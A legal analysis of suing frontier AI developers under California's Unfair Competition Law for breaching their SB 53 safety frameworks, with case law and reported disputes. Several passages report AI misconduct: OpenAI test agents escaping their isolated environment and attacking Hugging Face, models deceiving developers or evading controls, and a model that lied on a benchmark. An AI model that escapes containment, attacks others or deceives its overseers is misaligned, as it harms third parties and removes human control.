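# Using California's Unfair Competition Law to Enforce SB 53 Against AI Developers

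## What do SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law say?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates the safety of the most powerful AI models. It requires the largest developers to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and to keep the commitments in it. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is a much older and more general statute on business conduct, with no provisions on AI. It matters here because its definition of unfair competition includes "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff sue a business over a practice that breaks some other law.

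Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the UCL also lets private plaintiffs sue if they meet certain conditions. Someone who loses money when an AI developer departs from its published safety framework might therefore try to sue under the UCL, citing SB 53 as the law the developer broke. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, so for now most of the argument is about the wording of the statutes.

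### Whom SB 53 covers

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it set stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk environment. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

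The narrower bill relies heavily on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. The legislature's findings in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) give a reason for making the bargain compulsory: the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

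Coverage under SB 53 depends first on computing power. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A company can therefore be a frontier developer even if it has not released the model and only its own staff use it.

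A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a framework and comply with it.

The framework itself concerns one kind of danger, "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

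- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the billion-dollar damage threshold. Most consumer complaints about AI products, such as wrong answers, lost privacy, or a chatbot's bad advice to one person, are therefore far outside this definition.

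### What developers must do

The central duty is in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies once a model crosses them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and the risks of using its own models internally.

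SB 53 specifies the subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide what to commit to on each. It does not set a capability level at which a company must stop or list required safeguards. Because each developer must comply with what it wrote, two developers can have quite different obligations under the same section, and one that committed to little has little it can violate.

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but it must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anyone alleging a framework breach, meaning that a large frontier developer failed to comply with its own published framework, would have to establish which version was in force at the time of the alleged breach.

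Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to keep its own safety commitments when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying such risks. The group objected to what OpenAI did after it classified the model. The complaint did not depend on the model having hurt anyone, and section 22757.12 does not require such harm.

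Every frontier developer must also post a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfill the framework for that model. Many developers already issue system cards or model cards at launch, and a card that contains the required information can serve as the report.

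Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

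That reporting duty covers only four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. The first is unauthorized access to, tampering with, or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

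In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Yet the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The duty to comply with a framework is separate from the duty to report, and a developer could breach it before, during or without any such incident.

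SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that skips a safeguard required by its framework could therefore violate SB 53 a second time by claiming to have applied it. Skipping the safeguard would breach the framework even if the developer said nothing about it.

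An outsider trying to prove any of this starts with limited material. The framework and the transparency reports are public, but developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which ordinarily lets the public demand government documents.

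### Who can enforce SB 53

Section 22757.15 makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty for any of four violations: not publishing or transmitting a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Under the next subdivision, it must be recovered in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". Smaller frontier developers owe several of the duties above, but the section attaches no penalty to their breaches.

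Nothing in this part of the act gives anyone else the right to sue. When a statute lets private persons sue over violations of it, lawyers call that right a private right of action. California's legislature can choose to grant one, as it did in SB 1119, a law on chatbots that act as companions to minors, which Newsom signed in September 2026. Under that law, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) noted that the other bills in its review of the session left enforcement to state agencies, the Attorney General or both.

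SB 53 contains one private right of action, in its whistleblower provisions, which are in the Labor Code. They protect "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the protected disclosure contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

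Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, described the relief in these suits as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. That fairly describes the remedies the section lists, though the section adds that they are cumulative with remedies under other California laws. Either way, the suit concerns the employee's treatment. An engineer who is fired for reporting a framework breach can sue over the firing, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty for the breach.

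The legislature appears not to have amended these provisions in its 2026 session, although OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom instead signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records it as a new chapter of the Government Code, separate from SB 53's. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029.

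SB 53's coverage may change sooner. The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would have to enact any change. The department's 2026 request for public comment still used the original thresholds.

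### The Unfair Competition Law

Section 17200 of the same code, where the UCL begins, has not been amended since 1992, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17200* (2026). As quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17200*, its definition of unfair competition includes any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The definition also includes deceptive or misleading advertising and anything that California's separate false-advertising provisions prohibit.

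Lawyers call the three adjectives "prongs". Because the statute joins them with "or", a plaintiff needs to establish only one.

The unlawful prong covers business practices that break another law, such as a contractor taking jobs without the license that state law requires. Here the other law would be SB 53, and the practice would be a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The fraudulent prong covers practices likely to deceive the public. The website deceptive.design, which catalogs manipulative product design, lists the weight-loss company Noom among its UCL examples. Noom settled claims that it lured customers into "risk-free" trials that were hard to cancel and turned into costly automatic renewals.

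The unfair prong is the vaguest. It can cover a practice that harms consumers or competitors even if no specific law forbids it and nobody was misled. A possible example from the same website is a class action's allegation that Nintendo pushed players into in-game purchases by putting obstacles in the way of those who did not buy.

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some county and city lawyers may sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. A private person who has suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice may also sue. Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) defines "person" to include companies and associations. A successful private plaintiff can obtain an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money or property. Public prosecutors can also collect civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

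California has already used the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) against an AI developer. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public", in the words of the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Xinhua lists the claims as violations of the UCL and public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta could also have sued under SB 53, which lets the Attorney General seek penalties. A private plaintiff cannot sue under SB 53 and would have to argue that a developer's breach of its framework is "unlawful" under the UCL.

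The statutory text supports arguments on both sides of whether a private person who has lost money because a developer broke its own framework can sue over the breach under the UCL. Section 17200 refers to "any" unlawful business practice and makes no exception for laws that only the Attorney General enforces. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue for its penalties, but one of its closing sections also states that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the UCL was already law when the legislature passed SB 53.

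## How does borrowing work, and does it reach a developer's breach of its own framework?

California lawyers use the word "borrowing" for a UCL claim that rests on a violation of another law. The other law is the borrowed statute, which here would be SB 53. To win, a private plaintiff would have to establish four things:

1. The developer engaged in a business act or practice, such as releasing a model without a promised test. One release may be enough, because section 17200 covers an "act" as well as a "practice".
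2. Another law forbids that conduct. The plaintiff would cite section 22757.12, which requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework.
3. The developer violated that law. The plaintiff would have to prove the same breach that the Attorney General would have to prove in a suit for SB 53's penalties.
4. The plaintiff meets the UCL's own conditions for a private suit, including a loss of money or property.

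A plaintiff who establishes all four gets the UCL's remedies, not those of the borrowed statute, so SB 53's civil penalties would be unavailable. But the plaintiff does not need SB 53 to grant a right to sue, because the UCL grants one.

A claim under the unlawful prong depends on proving the violation it borrows. In a privacy suit over the Google Assistant, the plaintiffs' unlawful-prong claim failed because it depended on their other counts, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *A Roadmap to Litigating Privacy Claims*. Under the California Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Cel-Tech*, even a proven violation may not be enough if the legislature has barred the claim.

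### The colored salmon

A lawsuit over farmed salmon shows how borrowing works when the borrowed statute has no private right of action. Shoppers sued grocery chains, including Safeway, Costco and Whole Foods, for selling artificially colored salmon without telling customers. They alleged that farmers fed the fish chemicals to turn its otherwise grayish flesh pink. Shoppers took the color as a sign of the salmon's origin, quality and freshness.

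Two statutes with nearly identical wording required sellers to disclose the coloring. Only the United States government can enforce the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, apart from some suits by states. The plaintiffs instead borrowed California's Sherman Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Law, which leaves enforcement to state and local officials and gives shoppers no private right of action.

The grocery chains replied that the suit was in effect private enforcement of the federal act. The trial court and the Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court of California reversed in *Farm Raised Salmon Cases* (2008). The court reasoned that Congress had expressly allowed states to adopt identical labeling rules and had not limited the remedies states could provide for violations. The shoppers were therefore suing over a breach of California law. Nobody disputed that private parties could base a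 UCL claim on the Sherman Law, a point the same court had accepted in a 1983 case.

The suit then went back to the Court of Appeal, where the chains argued that courts should leave the matter to food regulators. The court rejected that argument and held that the trial judge had wrongly dismissed the case, according to the legal blog The UCL Practitioner's post *UCL/CLRA preemption case on remand* (2008).

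Nobody disputed that shoppers could sue under the UCL over a violation of the Sherman Law, even though they could not sue under the Sherman Law itself. For someone suing an AI developer, this is the most useful part of the decision.

But the salmon plaintiffs avoided the clause reserving enforcement to the government, because that clause was in the federal act and they borrowed a separate state law with the same duties. The court distinguished their case from earlier ones in which plaintiffs had tried to enforce the federal act directly. SB 53 contains both the duty to follow a framework and the clause naming the Attorney General as enforcer, and California appears to have no other statute with the same duty that plaintiffs could borrow instead. The decision supports borrowing in general, but the court had no reason to decide what happens when the borrowed statute itself names a single enforcer.

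### From company promise to legal duty

A plaintiff can borrow only a violation of law, and a company's promise is not a law. A developer that breaks a published commitment may be liable for breach of contract or for misleading the public, but breaking the commitment does not by itself make the developer's practice "unlawful".

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even if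 xAI was wrong, a plaintiff would have had no SB 53 violation to borrow, because the law did not take effect until 2026.

SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. Section 22757.12 requires a developer to comply with its framework, so breaching the framework violates the Business and Professions Code, even though the developer wrote the rule it broke. The bill's introductory summary describes a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework and omits the duty to comply, but a court would apply the enacted text, which includes that duty explicitly.

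That duty applies only to the developer's frontier AI framework, which SB 53 defines as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer can also publish other safety policies. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

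OpenAI also has two documents. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53, and it still uses the older Preparedness Framework. A plaintiff who catches a developer breaking a voluntary policy would have to show that the policy is also part of the statutory framework. Against OpenAI, the plaintiff could at least cite the company's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and could add that the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

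The definition may also exclude some of what a framework contains. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy European rules too, so it covers "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference. That risk does not obviously fit any of SB 53's three kinds of catastrophic incident. OpenAI could argue that the duty to comply does not cover its commitments on manipulation, although a plaintiff would answer that SB 53 requires compliance with the whole framework.

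### The comparison with privacy policies

Like SB 53, the California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 legally binds companies to policies they write themselves. The act, sections 22575 to 22579 of the same code, requires commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. An operator also violates the act if it fails to follow its posted policy, either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially.

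SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because its duty to comply with a framework does not mention knowledge, negligence or materiality. A plaintiff could therefore argue that any departure from the framework, even an innocent one, is a violation.

The privacy act is also easier to borrow because it names no enforcer and sets no penalty, which makes the UCL the obvious way to enforce it. A website operator therefore cannot object, as an AI developer could under SB 53, that a UCL plaintiff is bypassing the official the legislature chose.

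California used the UCL in this way in *People ex rel. Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.*, alleging that the airline's Fly Delta app violated the privacy act. The Court of Appeal held in 2016 that the federal Airline Deregulation Act preempted the suit. The case is evidence that the state considered the UCL suitable for such claims, but the court's reasoning is specific to airlines and does not settle whether the claims would succeed against other businesses.

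Private plaintiffs have had mixed results with UCL claims over privacy policies. In *Svenson v. Google Inc.* (2015), a federal judge in the Northern District of California let one such claim go forward. Alice Svenson had paid $1.77 for an app through Google Wallet, a payment service. She alleged that Google routinely gave users' personal information to app sellers, although its policies allowed sharing only in certain circumstances. Google Wallet's terms of service incorporated those policies, so the same alleged broken promise also supported a claim for breach of contract. An AI subscriber whose contract does not mention the developer's safety framework would have to rely much more heavily on the statute.

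In Hammerling, another suit against Google, the court rejected the contract claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google breached the statements they identified in its privacy policy, Inside Class Actions (2022) reported. Their UCL claim rested on the unfair prong, and the court held that it could not survive when the same conduct was neither fraudulent nor unlawful. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a private person can borrow the privacy act. But given how the contract claims failed, anyone with a complaint about a safety framework should expect to have to identify the specific statement the company breached, not just a general failure to live up to its policy.

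### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project has tried to find such words in OpenAI's documents. In February 2026 and again in September, it publicly accused the company of violating SB 53.

In February, The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards called for in its Preparedness Framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework calls for these safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities.

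OpenAI said the group had misread the passage. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but maintained that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

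The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

A court would have to decide what the passage meant before it could decide whether OpenAI broke it. Under California contract law, a court that cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity reads the text against the party that wrote it, and a plaintiff might ask the court to read the framework the same way. But a framework is not a contract with the plaintiff, and no court appears to have ruled on how to interpret a framework. SB 53 also requires courts to construe the act liberally, but it is unclear whether that rule applies to a document a company wrote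 to comply with the act.

The September accusation relied on the newer Frontier Governance Framework. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

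The group was particularly concerned about loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI had evaluated its new models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. According to The Midas Project, that framework does not include a loss-of-control assessment.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices align with particular regulations.

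OpenAI has a good defense on the missing tiers, based on the framework's wording. It wrote there that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It described most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and described its whole approach to manipulation in similar terms. It also said that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, which is not quite a promise to publish a tier for every category.

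The accusation about loss of control looks stronger. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and did not qualify that sentence with "where appropriate and practicable". If OpenAI made no such estimate for Astra, it arguably breached the framework. If it made one but left it out of the transparency report, which must summarize such assessments, it arguably breached the publication duty. A plaintiff could plead both breaches without knowing which had happened.

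OpenAI would probably deny leaving anything out. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported testing the model in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. It found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including circumventing controls. The parties would have to litigate whether such tests amount to a loss-of-control assessment, probably with expert witnesses.

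The state does not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected either accusation. In February, a representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. On September 29, two weeks after the second accusation became public, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) linked the subpoena to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The department added that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. That could include SB 53, but it is not a finding about The Midas Project's claims.

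### What makes a breach hard to prove

The wording problem extends beyond the passages that The Midas Project picked out. OpenAI wrote that it "may" seek input from outside experts, so failing to do so would be hard to call a breach. It described its decisions on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment". Even some firm commitments depend on the company's own opinion. For example, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. A plaintiff would have an easier time with its commitment to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, because that sets a fixed deadline.

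A plaintiff would face a similar difficulty with Google's framework. Google committed to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on the older model, and later said that Google had also conducted additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model. A plaintiff could easily prove the jump in the score, but would also have to prove which model users had been given, what evaluations Google had run, and that the framework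 required more.

Specialists can disagree about a threshold even after a dramatic incident. The attack on Hugging Face led some to ask whether OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as "High", the level below. According to Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability, such as one giving an attacker control over the core of a computer's operating system.

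Developers can also change the text, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a change without settling which version applies until then. Suppose a developer drops a required test from its framework on March 1, releases a model on March 2 and publishes the new version on March 30. A plaintiff would argue that the old version was still in force on March 2, because SB 53 requires a framework to be public and only that version was. The developer would reply that the 30-day period makes sense only if changes can take effect before publication.

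When OpenAI makes a material update to its framework, it sends the update to a committee of its foundation's board and publishes a changelog, which would at least leave a record of the dates. A later change does not excuse an earlier breach, since nothing in SB 53 makes modifications retroactive.

It may be less clear whether a developer has changed its framework at all. OpenAI tried to clarify the disputed passage of its framework in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably owed the public a revised framework and a justification. Otherwise, the clarification was only OpenAI's interpretation of the original words, and a court could disagree.

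SB 53's good-faith exception covers only the ban on false or misleading statements. A developer that reasonably believed it was following its framework, and said so, has a defense to the charge of making a false statement, but not to the charge of failing to comply with the framework. On the second charge, the reasonableness of its reading of the framework could still matter, but only as a reason for the court to adopt that reading.

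Evidence is also hard to get, because the public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries from the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not list private plaintiffs or journalists as recipients of protected disclosures, so inside information is more likely to reach the state than to reach someone planning a UCL suit.

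The Public Records Act exemption restricts what the public can demand from the government, but it does not necessarily keep these documents out of a lawsuit. A plaintiff could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its own copies, and the five-year rule on keeping unredacted text would help. But the plaintiff needs a viable complaint before they can use that evidence. In federal court, a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the judge need not accept bare conclusions, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in Svenson's case.

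Official powers do not guarantee success either. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Which duties are easiest to borrow

A plaintiff could try to borrow several SB 53 violations, including a framework breach. An outsider can prove much more about some of these violations than about others.

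| Duty | What a plaintiff would have to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the ten required subjects | The framework or a required subject is missing | The developer's website |
| Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The developer made a material change and published it late or without reasons | Old and new versions of the framework, and internal records of the date |
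| Post a transparency report by the time of release | The report or a required item is missing | The developer's website and system cards |
| Comply with the framework | The developer broke a specific commitment that was in force | Sometimes public documents, but mostly internal records |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | The statement was false or misleading in a way that mattered, and the good-faith exception does not apply | Public statements, compared with internal records |
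| Report critical safety incidents | An incident met the definition and the developer missed the deadline | Confidential reports and internal records |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The developer made an assessment and did not send a summary on schedule | Confidential correspondence with the state |

Breaches of the publication duties are the easiest to prove, because anyone can compare a system card with the list in section 22757.12 and see whether an item is missing. A vague summary is harder to challenge than a missing one, because SB 53 does not say how detailed the summaries must be.

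A missing document is also unlikely to cause financial loss, so a subscriber would struggle to explain how a paragraph missing from a system card cost them money. Skipping a safety test or a safeguard is more plausibly connected to a later hack or to the value of a product, but the company usually holds the evidence.

The most promising framework commitments to borrow are therefore those that require a specific action and produce public evidence of whether the developer took it, such as a promise to run a named test before every release and publish the result. If the developer releases a model without publishing the result, an outsider has reason to suspect a breach and a specific fact to allege in a complaint.

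A plaintiff could also base a claim on a developer's false statement. The statement is public, and a customer may have paid for the product because of it. But the plaintiff must show what was really happening inside the company and deal with the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that disclosed its reading of an ambiguous commitment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, would be well placed to invoke that exception.

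The duties to report to the state are the hardest to use. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a developer filed a report, and the definition of a critical safety incident excludes many alarming events, as the state's view of the Hugging Face attack shows. The Office of Emergency Services may also designate federal rules that a developer can follow instead of SB 53's incident-reporting section. A developer that chooses this option complies with that section if it meets the federal standard and violates SB 53 if it does not, so a plaintiff would first have to prove a breach of the federal standard.

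Borrowing could reach some violations that carry no penalty under SB 53, such as a smaller frontier developer's failure to post a transparency report. Liability under the UCL's unlawful prong depends on whether the defendant broke a law, and section 17200 does not require that law to carry a penalty. A smaller developer could respond that the legislature left out penalties on purpose. SB 53's framework duties do not apply to smaller developers.

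### A hypothetical breach

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer's framework commits it to test every new frontier model, before release, for the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help. The developer releases a new model without running the test. It has not changed the framework, and its own records confirm the omission. Because the commitment is unambiguous and no evidence is missing, the developer has clearly breached its framework.

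Three parties are considering a UCL suit:

- A subscriber has paid the developer $20 a month for ten months, or $200 in total.
- A company that the model hacked has spent $400,000 on repairs.
- A watchdog group has spent $30,000 of staff time on the breach.

All three could cite the same violation of section 22757.12, and none would have to show that the hack came close to SB 53's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic risk. But only the subscriber has paid the developer.

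## When does another statute's enforcement scheme block a UCL claim?

A plaintiff who proves that a business broke a statute can still lose a UCL claim if the legislature has barred UCL claims based on that statute. The bar can be express, and courts have occasionally inferred one that the statute did not state. But they do not infer a bar just because a statute names public enforcers and gives nobody else a right to sue. In the salmon case, for example, shoppers could base their UCL claim on such a statute.

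The cases are harder when a statute sets up its own system for handling violations but does not mention the UCL. California courts have let plaintiffs base UCL claims on some of these statutes but not others, and the decisions are not perfectly consistent.

### The test from *Cel-Tech*

The usual test comes from a dispute over cell phone prices. In the early 1990s, only two companies had federal licenses to provide cellular service in the Los Angeles area. One of them, L.A. Cellular, sold phones below cost to attract subscribers because it estimated that each new activation was worth $1,500. Rival phone dealers sued because they could not sell service to make up such losses.

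The dealers relied partly on the Unfair Practices Act, which forbids sales below cost if the seller's purpose is to injure competitors or destroy competition. The trial judge found that L.A. Cellular had sold below cost and harmed the dealers, but had meant only to compete with the other licensed company, so the claim under the act failed. L.A. Cellular argued that the UCL claim must fail too, because conduct that was lawful under the more specific statute could not violate the UCL.

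The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999). The court distinguished between not making an activity unlawful and making it lawful. It gave the example of the statute that defines robbery, which neither forbids nor permits murder. To block a UCL claim, another provision must "actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct".

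Lawyers call this protection a "safe harbor". As an example of a barred action, the court cited an earlier suit in which the owner of a mobile-home park accused lawyers of improperly soliciting residents as clients for a case against the park. A California statute gives people immunity from most civil suits over what they say in connection with litigation, and the owner could not avoid that immunity by calling the claim unfair competition.

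A safe harbor can also block a UCL suit by the government. The court approved the principle of a 1980 Court of Appeal decision about a packaging law that generally exempted wholesalers and retailers from liability. The Attorney General had tried to sue them under the UCL, and the Court of Appeal held that the UCL could not restore liability the legislature had expressly excluded.

*Cel-Tech* concerned the unfair prong, for which the court devised a separate test. When a plaintiff instead borrows a statute, that statute already forbids the conduct, so the defendant can rarely show that the law clearly permits it. The dispute is therefore usually about whether the legislature barred the suit.

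Defendants often rely on another sentence in the opinion that is looser than the test. The justices wrote that courts may not override the legislature if it "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie", but did not explain how a court should recognize such a conclusion when the legislature never wrote it down.

Lower courts have taken both strict and generous views of safe harbors. When sued, Johnson & Johnson argued that the Food and Drug Administration's clearance of a medical device protected the device's marketing. According to the Daily Journal's *Contours of safe harbor defense continue to shift*, the court disagreed because the clearance process only compared the device with an older one and did not clearly approve the marketing.

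Apple did better in a case about its restrictions on how customers pay for apps. California's antitrust law has long exempted companies that act alone, and according to the law firm Severson & Werson, the court held that the legislature's failure to change this created a safe harbor. That is hard to reconcile with the warning in *Cel-Tech* that failing to prohibit something is not the same as permitting it. But the ruling protected Apple from claims under the unfair prong, which a plaintiff does not need if the claim can be based on a violation of another statute.

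### Cigarettes and the word "expressly"

Under section 17205, the UCL's remedies are "cumulative" to those of other California laws "unless otherwise expressly provided". Another statute's fines therefore normally add to the UCL's remedies instead of replacing them.

The California Supreme Court examined the word "expressly" in *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), a year before *Cel-Tech*. Stop Youth Addiction, a for-profit corporation, had sued Lucky Stores and hundreds of other retailers for selling cigarettes to children. It wanted an injunction and $10 billion in restitution, payable to the State of California.

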